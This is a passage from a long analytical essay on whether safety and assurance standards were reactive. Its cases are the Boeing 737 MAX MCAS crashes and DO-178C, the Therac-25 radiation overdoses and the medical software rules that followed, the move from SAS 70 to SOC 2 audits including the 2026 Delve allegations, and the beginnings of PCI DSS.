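Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) reconstructs both accidents. Daniels helped write DO-178C, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the standard was at fault.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and its nose tended to rise when it was already pitched high. Boeing found no effective aerodynamic fix, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated based on readings from one of two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

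The MCAS code appears to have done what its requirements specified, but those requirements were unsafe because they let one bad sensor trigger the system repeatedly. A more ordinary software mistake elsewhere in the aircraft meant that an alert telling pilots the two sensors disagreed worked only on planes with an optional display. The supplier had accidentally introduced this dependency while fixing something else, and Boeing's tests missed it. The missing alert did not cause the dives, but it would have given both crews a clue.

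The bad requirements stemmed from a bad hazard classification. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as "major", which put the software at level C and allowed one failure per 100,000 hours, a rate that a single device can usually meet. For this rating, Boeing assumed that MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees and that pilots would respond promptly. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds without repeating the simulator tests of the hazard. Level C did not require a detailed analysis of individual component failures, and nobody tested what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly.

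Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an analysis on an avionics website, argues that the rating should have been at least "hazardous". On earlier Boeing airliners, a pilot could stop a runaway stabiliser just by moving the control column. MCAS overrode that protection, so the pilot also had to use a trim switch within the same three seconds.

Accounts differ on which level MCAS was assigned. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) cites reports that it was level B. Level B would have added only eight objectives, and checking the code against its requirements would not have revealed that the requirements were wrong. A "hazardous" rating would have mattered more for the aircraft's design, because such failures must be a hundred times rarer, which usually requires redundant components.

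The rating also affected who checked the work. The FAA lets trusted manufacturers approve lower-risk items on its behalf, and it would not normally join audits of level C software from an established supplier. Boeing's authorised staff did the independent oversight instead. By underrating the hazard, Boeing reduced both the analysis and the outside scrutiny that might have corrected the rating. *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (Polek, 2019) reported that an international panel of regulators found the FAA had inadequate awareness of MCAS and only "limited involvement" in overseeing it. Delegation was only part of the reason. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to a $243.6 million fine to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA by concealing information about MCAS.

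Boeing and the FAA responded weakly to the first crash. They reminded pilots of the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, without mentioning MCAS. The Ethiopian crew followed that procedure and switched off the electric trim, but at their speed the air pressed so hard on the tail that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They appear to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time. After this second crash, the FAA was still among the last regulators to ground the aircraft.

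The House committee that investigated the crashes was soon drafting certification reforms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act ended FAA staff bonuses tied to manufacturers' schedules and introduced civil penalties for company supervisors who interfere with employees working on the FAA's behalf. It also authorised money for the FAA to hire more technical staff and required an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The law was clearly a reaction to the crashes, but it dealt mainly with oversight and left DO-178C in place.

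It is less clear whether DO-178C should also have changed. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) suggests that DO-178C's focus on testing may distract engineers from getting the requirements right. Rushby had warned in 2011 that the handover from aircraft requirements to software requirements was a weak point. One remedy is a safety case, a written argument for why a system is safe, which might have exposed Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions. The drafters of DO-178C discussed requiring safety cases but decided against it, according to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*. Safety cases don't guarantee safety, however. After a British military Nimrod crashed in 2006, an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

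### What earlier crashes had already built

One objection is that DO-178 could be anticipatory only because decades of crashes had already led to the creation of a regulator. Much of this is true. Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and a few months after two more mid-air collisions. The European derivation of the one-in-a-billion target starts from the accident rate of older aircraft. Rushby's first explanation for the safety record is the industry's habit of investigating accidents, which could develop only because accidents had happened.

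However, some parts of the system did not begin with a crash. The federal government started certifying aircraft under a 1926 law that the industry had sought because it believed commercial aviation could not grow without federal safety rules. RTCA (2025) traces its origin to 1935, when too many organisations were researching aeronautical radio independently and needed someone to coordinate them. The 1980 committee also could not have learned from earlier crashes how to review code or trace a requirement to a test.

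A history of disasters is also neither necessary nor sufficient for early software rules. The Orange Book had no comparable history of computer disasters to draw on. American drug regulators had a history of disasters, but they had no equivalent of DO-178 for medical devices when the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, began killing patients in the same decade.

Crashes helped build an agency with the power to keep an unproven aircraft on the ground. This power gave manufacturers a reason to agree in advance on what would count as proof for software. Computer companies had much less reason to cooperate with the Orange Book's evaluators, because they could sell an unrated machine to almost anyone outside the government.

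## Therac-25 and the rules for medical device software

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. It went on sale in late 1982, the year aviation got its first software standard, and AECL installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients are known to have received massive overdoses. These accidents influenced American regulators, but there is little evidence for the popular claim that the accidents also led to IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, which came out in 2006.

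### A machine that relied on its software

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours directly with a beam of electrons. For deeper ones, it aimed a much stronger beam at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter then evened out and weakened. In *Medical Devices*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes how a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. One position held magnets that spread the electrons, another held the target and filter, and a third held a mirror that let the operator line up the patient using ordinary light, with the beam off. The main danger was that the machine would fire the stronger electron beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

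An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if something was out of place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that a single programmer developed the software over several years, reusing parts from older machines and leaving little documentation. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL apparently ignored software errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

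The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the machine onto the market because AECL showed that it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. About 94% of medical devices took this route in 1984, according to *FDA*, a page on the website Computing Cases. The machine's software was based on that of older models, but those models had kept their interlocks.

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and a dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people exposed. The doses below are estimates, and clinics that later re-created the faults got widely varying results.

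| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer, later repaired by surgery |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months |
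| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 25,000 when AECL re-created it | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; also had terminal cancer |

### Two software faults

In Tyler, the fault depended on how fast the operator typed. Most treatments used X-rays, so she habitually typed "x" for the mode. When she needed electrons, she moved the cursor back up and changed the entry to "e". But once the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, the software could treat the prescription as complete and start setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds. The program was supposed to check for changes during that time, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. If the operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, her screen showed the corrected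 prescription, but one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays.

The beam overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose, so they showed a dose far below the real one. In the first Tyler accident, the console displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose of 6 units when the operator had requested 202. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, and it fired again.

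A counter overflow caused the second Yakima overdose. While the operator prepared a treatment, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times, adding one to a variable on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position whenever the variable was not zero. But the variable was a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, with the turntable still in the mirror position. The machine fired at full energy with no target in place and no magnets spreading the beam. AECL fixed the error by giving the variable a constant value on each pass instead of adding to it.

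The Therac-20 is the best evidence that the missing interlocks turned software errors into injuries, because it had the same typing fault but still had protective circuits. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. The circuits had kept the beam off each time, so these near misses had looked like a minor electrical problem until he investigated.

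### Eleven months of denials

AECL had a warning within weeks of the first overdose, when the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading them. The company's engineers told him it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a turntable switch, though it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch and told customers that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. AECL recalled the machines for this repair, but its letter to American users did not mention that a patient had been hurt. When staff at Yakima reported the third injury, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The Yakima physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement was one reason the staff had not suspected an overdose.

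Canadian officials came closer to a remedy in November 1985, when they asked AECL to install an independent device to verify the turntable's position, as a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had already recommended. They also wanted dose malfunctions to shut down the treatment completely, so that operators could not simply press "P" to continue. People could see the value of both changes without finding the software faults, but AECL had made neither by the time of the Tyler accidents.

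The FDA depended on AECL for information because it required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. The agency apparently did not hear about the Georgia patient until after the Tyler accidents, which it first learned of from the Texas health department. Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, uncovered the typing fault by working with the operator until they could reproduce it. Leveson and Turner give users most of the credit for getting the machine fixed.

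AECL first responded to the typing fault with a letter telling customers to remove the cap of the "up" key and disable the switch with electrical tape. On 2 May 1986, eleven months after the first overdose, the FDA declared the machine defective. The agency complained that AECL's letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and demanded a corrective action plan. When the FDA asked for a software test plan, AECL replied that no single plan existed. The two were still negotiating in January 1987, when the sixth overdose occurred.

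In February 1987, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise customers to stop routine use of the machine. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. AECL's final plan for correcting the machine, in July, included more than 20 changes. One was a circuit that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. Another was the independent turntable sensor that Canadian officials had requested 20 months earlier. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

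### Software rules were already under discussion

Federal auditors warned the FDA about device software nearly four years before the first Therac-25 overdose. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found 78 cases of unreliable computerised devices between 1976 and 1979, and software problems in 13 of the 24 it reviewed (*Software Used in Medical Devices Needs Better Controls*, 1981). In one case, a manufacturer recalled 885 blood gas analysers because their calculations could have led doctors to give the wrong amount of medication. The FDA had just formed a task group on software, and American medical physicists had set up their own in 1979 to check programs that calculate radiation doses. GAO warned that a formal standard could take five to ten years and suggested having manufacturers or third parties certify software in the meantime. Work on software rules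 therefore began before the Therac-25 accidents, but after other, less serious failures.

The FDA produced more documents after the accidents, including a technical reference on software development in July 1987 and a draft policy on regulating computer products that September. In September 1988 it drafted guidance for the staff who review computer-controlled devices, and issued a version in 1991. The accidents probably sped up this work, since the agency had just spent over a year getting an acceptable corrective action plan from AECL. The accidents also prompted a congressional inquiry in 1986. The Christian Science Monitor's *House Study Exposes Bad Software* reported the inquiry's conclusion that the FDA lacked adequate means to test the software it regulated.

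The FDA also prepared a general software policy in 1989 but eventually gave up on it. According to the law firm Mintz in *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021), it did so because software products had multiplied and become too varied and complex.

The Safe Medical Devices Act of November 1990 required hospitals to report serious incidents, which closed the reporting gap that had helped to hide the Georgia case. The gap extended beyond radiation machines. GAO had told Congress a year earlier that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in hospitals. The Act also let the FDA regulate how companies design devices, whereas it had previously regulated only how they made them.

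The FDA used this power in October 1996 to introduce "design controls", which required manufacturers to plan the design of a device, write down its requirements, and confirm that the result met users' needs. All devices automated with software had to comply. FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* (1996) justifies the rule with studies of many recalls rather than a single accident. Design errors accounted for about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989, in products ranging from pacemakers to patient chair lifts. In a second study, covering 1983 to 1991, over 90% of software-related failures were due to design errors, usually a failure to validate the software before production.

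The FDA said it had recognised poor design control as a major cause of recalls "since early 1984", more than a year before the first Therac-25 overdose. It also wanted its rules to match international quality standards. Design controls were a reaction to a run of recalls, and they would probably have come at about the same time without the Therac-25.

### Did the Therac-25 produce IEC 62304?

IEC 62304 sets out the processes a manufacturer should follow to plan, write, test and maintain medical software. These processes would have exposed many of AECL's failings, including the missing specifications and test plan. But they would expose the same failings in almost any careless developer, so the match between the standard and AECL's failings is weak evidence that the drafters had the Therac-25 in mind.

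The standard also had more direct predecessors. Its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission, had issued a standard for programmable medical equipment in 1996, and IEC 62304 took much of its structure from ISO/IEC 12207, a 1995 standard for software of any kind. This suggests that the committee was mainly adapting ordinary software practice to medicine. Showing that the Therac-25 accidents led to the standard would require a committee document that gives them as a reason for starting the work. Leveson does not mention such a link in her review of the accidents 30 years later, though she would have good reason to. The drafters may well have known about the Therac-25, as most software engineers do, but that doesn't establish that the accidents prompted their work.

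The gap of roughly 20 years makes the claim harder to test, because hundreds of software recalls happened in between. It also overstates how long regulators took to act, since the FDA had draft guidance within a year or two of the last overdose. Binding rules took much longer. The FDA spent six years turning its new legal power into design controls, partly because it consulted about 280 commenters on one draft and 175 on the next, and it did not enforce the controls until June 1998. An international standard prompted by an accident could take a decade or two to arrive, and the technology would keep changing in the meantime.

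### Recalls and overdoses after the rules

Software recalls increased after design controls took effect. Software caused 6% of device recalls between 1983 and 1997 and 11.3% between 1999 and 2005, according to figures collected in *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu, 2011). From 2002 to 2010, 537 recalls of software-based devices affected more than 1.5 million units. By 2006 more than half the devices on the American market involved software, so recalls would have risen even if each device had become somewhat safer, and the increase does not prove that the rules failed.

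Fu describes two failures of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the bloodstream. One pump registered a single key press as two and so read 20 millilitres as 200. Another shut down because of a programming error, and the patient suffered brain death. Fu argues that most such problems come from ignoring well-known engineering methods, especially in specifying what a device must do, and that the aviation industry applies these methods more consistently. He notes that IEC 62304 governs how companies develop software but not the requirements themselves, where many flaws begin.

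In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) makes the same criticism of nearly all standards for safety-critical software. She reports that radiation overdoses have continued and that engineers in many industries still replace hardware protection with software. She calls the FDA's original response impressive but its follow-through weak, with more emphasis on reporting accidents than on preventing them. She attributes part of the problem to how slowly standards are updated, since one that prescribes a particular technique can become outdated almost immediately and stay that way for a decade.

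Leveson also objects to using calculated failure rates to justify a design. In every software accident she has studied, she writes, managers had relied on a risk assessment that ruled the accident out. She contrasts this reliance with SUBSAFE, a safety programme the US Navy created after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. The Navy had been losing a submarine about every three years, but by 2017 it had lost none in the programme. SUBSAFE accepts only evidence that someone can verify, which would have excluded AECL's estimate of one in 100 billion.

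## From SAS 70 to SOC 2: audit reports on service providers

The hospitals that bought the Therac-25 had to take AECL's word for how it had tested the machine. Companies face a similar problem whenever they outsource part of their work. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued a standard for one version of this problem, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, or SAS 70. American businesses now routinely ask for a report based on one of its successors, SOC 2, before they trust a software company with their data.

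### One audit for many customers

Suppose a manufacturer hires a payroll company to calculate its employees' wages. Wages are a large expense, so the manufacturer's auditor cannot vouch for the accounts without knowing that the payroll company adds up hours correctly and stops anyone from adding fake employees to the payroll. If every customer's auditor checked this in person, a payroll company with 500 customers would face 500 separate inspections. SAS 70 let the payroll company hire one auditor to examine its controls (the procedures that prevent or catch errors) and send the report to every customer's auditor.

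In *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011), a column for ISACA, an association of IT auditors, the accounting professor Tommie Singleton wrote that without a SAS 70 report, the customer's auditor would have had to do a lot of expensive manual testing. He mentions no scandal, and SAS 70 replaced a 1982 AICPA standard on the same subject. Accountants wrote it to avoid duplicating work, rather than in response to an incident or in anticipation of one.

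### Enron, WorldCom and a new legal duty

Enron, an energy trader, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran. On 25 June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later.

The Senate Banking Committee had approved its version of the bill on 18 June, a week before WorldCom's admission. The text was therefore a response to Enron, but WorldCom probably explains many of the votes when the full Senate passed the bill 97–0 on 15 July. Part of the text was older than either fraud. In 1991, after a wave of bank failures, Congress had ordered large banks to report on their internal controls and have an auditor examine the report. This fits Birkland's finding about ready-made proposals.

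Section 404 of the Act extended a similar duty to publicly listed companies. Managers must assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the auditor must examine those controls too. Managers kept this duty even when they outsourced the work. In 2004 the audit regulator created by the Act told auditors that controls at service providers counted, and that a SAS 70 report could serve as evidence if it included tests of how well the controls operated. After that, a payroll company with listed customers practically needed such a report.

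The mandate was therefore reactive, as the weak form of the belief predicts, even though the frauds had little to do with the problem that SAS 70 addressed. Executives at Enron and WorldCom falsified the accounts themselves, and no payroll company or data centre had misled them. Demand for the reports would probably have grown without the mandate, though more slowly, as companies outsourced more.

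### A security badge with no security rules

Providers soon found that a SAS 70 report helped them sell their services. Singleton writes that data centres, cloud companies and benefits administrators often met prospective customers whose main worry was security, and that a SAS 70 report reassured them. A hospital that outsourced its pharmacy might accept one as evidence that the pharmacy would protect patients' privacy. Many large companies posted their reports online as a "seal of approval". Yet SAS 70 was explicitly limited to controls over financial reporting.

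It also contained no standard set of controls. The provider's managers chose which controls the auditor would test, and the auditor could not add others. A data centre could list its door locks and leave out its server passwords. If the locks worked, the auditor would confirm it, and a customer who knew only that the data centre had "passed a SAS 70 audit" would not know that the passwords had not been tested. Singleton worried that managers might overlook a critical control by accident, but the rule also let them leave one out deliberately.

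SAS 70 sold very well as proof of security even though it specified no security features. The Orange Book failed in the opposite way, specifying security features in detail but attracting few buyers.

### What SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3 cover

In 2010 and 2011 the AICPA replaced the part of SAS 70 that governed providers' reports with three kinds of report, called Service Organization Controls (SOC) reports (now System and Organization Controls). Auditors wrote SOC 1 reports under a new standard, SSAE 16, which took effect on 15 June 2011. SSAE 16 was almost identical to an international standard, so the AICPA was also aligning American practice with that of other countries.

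| Report | Subject | What the auditor judges it against | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls that affect customers' financial statements | Control objectives for the service | The provider, its customers and their auditors |
| SOC 2 | Security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | The trust services criteria | Customers, regulators and partners who understand the system |
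| SOC 3 | The same subjects as SOC 2 | The trust services criteria | Anyone; it is short and omits the detailed tests |

The trust services criteria are the AICPA's main answer to the missing list of controls. They cover five subjects: security (keeping intruders out), availability (keeping the service running), processing integrity (processing data completely and accurately), confidentiality (protecting confidential business information) and privacy (handling personal information properly). The criteria describe results and let the provider choose how to achieve them, so one provider might restrict access to its servers with passwords and another with hardware keys. But an auditor can now object that the chosen controls do not meet the criteria. The AICPA had earlier work to draw on, because accountants had offered a service called SysTrust, based on similar principles, since 1999.

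Providers' managers must now sign a written assertion that their description of the system is fair and that its controls are suitably designed. Chris Halterman, who chaired the AICPA's task force on trust services, set out the requirements in *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), an article in the institute's own magazine, Journal of Accountancy. The auditor adds an independent attestation to the managers' self-attestation.

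A Type 1 report covers the description and design of the controls, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of time. Suppose a departing employee must lose access to the system within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the provider has a procedure for this and whether it would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also picks some employees who left during the period and checks when their accounts were closed. Halterman wrote that no generally accepted minimum period existed for SOC 2, so managers decide how long it is, usually after talking to the auditor.

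SOC 2 is not a certification, though vendors often sell it as one. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explained why in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026). A SOC 2 report may cover any combination of the five subjects, so two companies with the same badge may have had very different examinations. The report is more useful than the badge because it contains the auditor's opinion and, if it is a Type 2 report, the results of each test.

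### How the system boundary changes the result

The provider's managers decide which of their services the report will cover. Imagine a company that stores a million medical records for clinics. Clinics use its live service, and 40 employees can access it, each with a personal login and a hardware key. The company also keeps a full copy of the records in a second database for its analysts, and 200 employees share one password to it. The managers ask for a Type 2 report on security.

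If they draw the boundary around the live service, the auditor tests the logins, finds that they work and gives a clean opinion. That opinion is accurate, but it covers only one of the two places where the company keeps the records. A thief who learns the shared password can still take all million records from the analysts' database. If the boundary includes both databases, the same auditor using the same criteria will find the shared password, report it and perhaps refuse a clean opinion.

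The managers can narrow the report further. If they leave out availability, the report provides no evidence that clinics can open their records during a power cut. If the company rents its servers from a cloud provider, they can also exclude that provider's controls and refer customers to the provider's own SOC 2 report.

The AICPA foresaw some of this. Halterman told managers to consider what their customers need when setting the scope, and told auditors to consider, before accepting the work, whether readers might misunderstand the report. Both safeguards depend on customers reading the system description and noticing what is missing. In November 2026 the AICPA proposed new criteria for writing that description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

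### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The provider also chooses and pays its auditor, as organic farmers pay their certifiers and cloud companies pay the firms that review them for US government approval. This is practical because a provider may have thousands of customers, none of whom wants to pay for an audit that benefits the rest. Accountants also have a licence and a reputation to protect, but an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client to one who finds fewer.

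Enron shows that an auditor's reputation is not always enough of a safeguard. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Sarbanes-Oxley banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit and set up a regulator to inspect the auditors' work. It also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor. None of these protections was designed for SOC 2, where the main checks are state licensing boards and peer review, in which one accounting firm examines a sample of another's work.

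An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are paid strongly affects what they report. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported in 2013 on factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than the judgements in a SOC 2 report.

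Software vendors now also have a commercial interest in SOC 2 examinations. Dozens sell tools that collect evidence for them, which can save everyone time, and some also refer customers to an accounting firm. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) describes vendors promising "compliance" within weeks or even hours. In the article, Terry O'Brien, an auditor on the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, complains that any five reports from such an operation would be the same apart from the client's logo. The accountants in the article have a reason to disparage these cheaper competitors, because they are losing business to them, but anyone who has several of the reports can check O'Brien's claim by comparing them.

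### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused one of these vendors, Delve, of producing fake audits on a large scale. Two MIT dropouts founded the company in 2023, and investors had valued it at $300 million. The author, who writes as DeepDelver (*Delve*, 2026), claims to work for a former customer and to have investigated with users at other customers.

In late December 2025, several hundred customers received an email saying that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public. DeepDelver analysed 575 leaked files, including 494 SOC 2 reports, and alleges in a post that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real checks. The post also describes ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, which customers could adopt with a click.

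DeepDelver searched the 494 reports for particular sentences and found one awkward sentence about security software in 493 of them. People often repeat this as a finding that 493 of the reports were nearly identical. The match shows that the reports shared a template, but many honest auditors use templates too. Delve defended itself by attributing the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

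The test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver counted 259 Type 2 reports, and in all of them the auditor's conclusions stated that the company had lost no customers and had made no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities during the period. All 259 also contained the same grammatical error in the sentence about security incidents. Suppose each company had a 90% chance of making no significant staff changes. If the companies were independent of one another, the chance that none of the 259 made any would be:

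0.9²⁵⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 700 billion

Even with a 99% chance for each company, it would be only about 7%. Someone almost certainly wrote these conclusions without checking each company. This does not prove that auditors signed false reports, because Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, described the leaked documents as drafts, and an auditor could have corrected a draft before signing it. DeepDelver replied that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its system, which would be the wrong order even if someone corrected the drafts later.

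The author also admits that customers played a part. The author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken a week, and kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to a buyer's security questions. The price had dropped from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations. Some large buyers never opened the report. Others asked for evidence the company did not have, and it lost several deals. If this account is accurate, the buyers who asked questions provided more protection than the auditors did.

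Delve denies the accusations. In a video on 3 April, its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", and Kaushik said the posts relied on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

Kaushik confirmed in an email to customers that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and Inc. reported that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x were moving to rival platforms. These events do not establish fraud, and Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, cautions that the allegations remain unproven.

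### How the AICPA responded

The AICPA posted a notice that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name. It promised to act against any members who had broken professional standards and to help refer unlicensed firms to state boards of accountancy. It has no comparable power over a software company, which is not a member and does not sign the reports.

Its ethics staff also published guidance on dealings with vendors, summarised in Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026). The auditor must set the examination fee, even if a vendor sells the examination as part of a package. Auditors should be wary of depending on one vendor for most of their clients, of deadlines that ignore the work required, and of contracts that stop them from criticising the vendor. The guidance addresses pressure from the vendor, but the provider still chooses and pays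 the auditor.

The most useful change is in peer review. A reviewer who reads one SOC 2 report cannot tell whether the firm has issued the same report to all its clients. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that a single file was often insufficient, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If there are warning signs, such as deadlines that look unreasonable, the review team may compare about five examinations led by different partners. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work does not meet professional standards. This inexpensive check is close to the comparison O'Brien proposed in February.

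The dates suggest that the Delve scandal accounts for only part of this. The magazine published O'Brien's complaint on 1 February, after the December email to customers but several weeks before DeepDelver's post. The working group was already assessing whether SOC 2 reports met readers' needs. The scandal probably hastened the new instructions to peer reviewers, and Pawlicki acknowledged the media attention to allegations of fraud. There is much less reason to connect it with the revision of the trust services criteria that the AICPA proposed in October. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the proposal is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

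The same month, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). Buyers of AI services will therefore face some of the same questions about what the assessor examined and who paid for the assessment.

### Accounting fraud, misuse and security breaches

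Only the mandate of 2002–04 was clearly a response to accounting fraud, and it gave legal weight to SAS 70, then already a decade old, without changing its text. The SOC reports of 2010–11 addressed the misuse of SAS 70. Halterman wrote that customers had often asked for SAS 70 reports on matters unrelated to their accounts, and the new system gave them a proper report on those matters. The misuse was a persistent misunderstanding that suited providers, not an incident or a run of losses, so the SOC reports do not count as reactive either.

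The best evidence that security failures played a part is Halterman's opening remark that "several prominent internal control breakdowns" had increased demand for reports on subjects other than financial reporting. He names none of them and doesn't link the criteria to any particular failure. Breaches may well have made customers more anxious to see a report, and without that anxiety fewer contracts would require one. But no particular breach appears to have produced SAS 70, SSAE 16 or SOC 2. SOC 2 also became a near-requirement through thousands of private contracts, without a law or a single disaster, which counts against the weak form of the belief.

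## PCI DSS: security rules for payment cards

Unlike SOC 2, which spread because thousands of customers asked for it in individual contracts, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) spread because a handful of card companies required it of every business that stores, processes or transmits their card data. Those companies, led by Visa, were responding to online fraud, which caused them steady, small losses.

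### Fraud in the first online shops

In July 2000 the research firm Gartner surveyed more than 160 companies and found 12 times as much card fraud in online sales as in shops (Cox 2000, *Survey*). Computerworld's *Gartner Survey Sparks Debate on Net Retail Fraud* reported that some observers doubted the problem was so bad. Gartner later estimated that more than $700 million in online sales were lost to fraud in 2001, or 1.14% of the total. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that this was 19 times the offline rate, which implies an offline rate of about 0.06%. In 2005 Visa told Congress that the fraud rate across its whole system was 0.05%, so Gartner's second estimate is at least plausible.

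Visa approved its Cardholder Information Security Program in 1999, introduced it in 2000 and made it compulsory from 2001, according to *Visa's Digital Dozen* (Franz, 2004), a guide by someone who had been through the audit. The programme had twelve requirements, such as installing a firewall, encrypting card data sent over public networks and giving each computer user a separate ID. Most were ordinary good practice. A stricter rule banned merchants from keeping the contents of a card's magnetic stripe, however well they protected the data, because a thief needs it to make a counterfeit card.

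Franz adds that Visa worried about customers who were too nervous to shop online. The programme was therefore partly an attempt to win sales, but it was mainly a reaction to a series of losses, and we can explain it without pointing to any one break-in.

MasterCard, American Express and Discover had their own schemes, listed in TaoSecurity's *Payment Card Industry Security Guidelines* (2005), and a shop that took these cards and Visa had to satisfy all four schemes. The common standard, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), is dated 15 December 2004 and again has twelve requirements. It mainly saved merchants from duplicated work, as SAS 70 had done for payroll companies. In September 2006 the four companies and the Japanese card company JCB set up a council to maintain the standard.

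### Rules without a law

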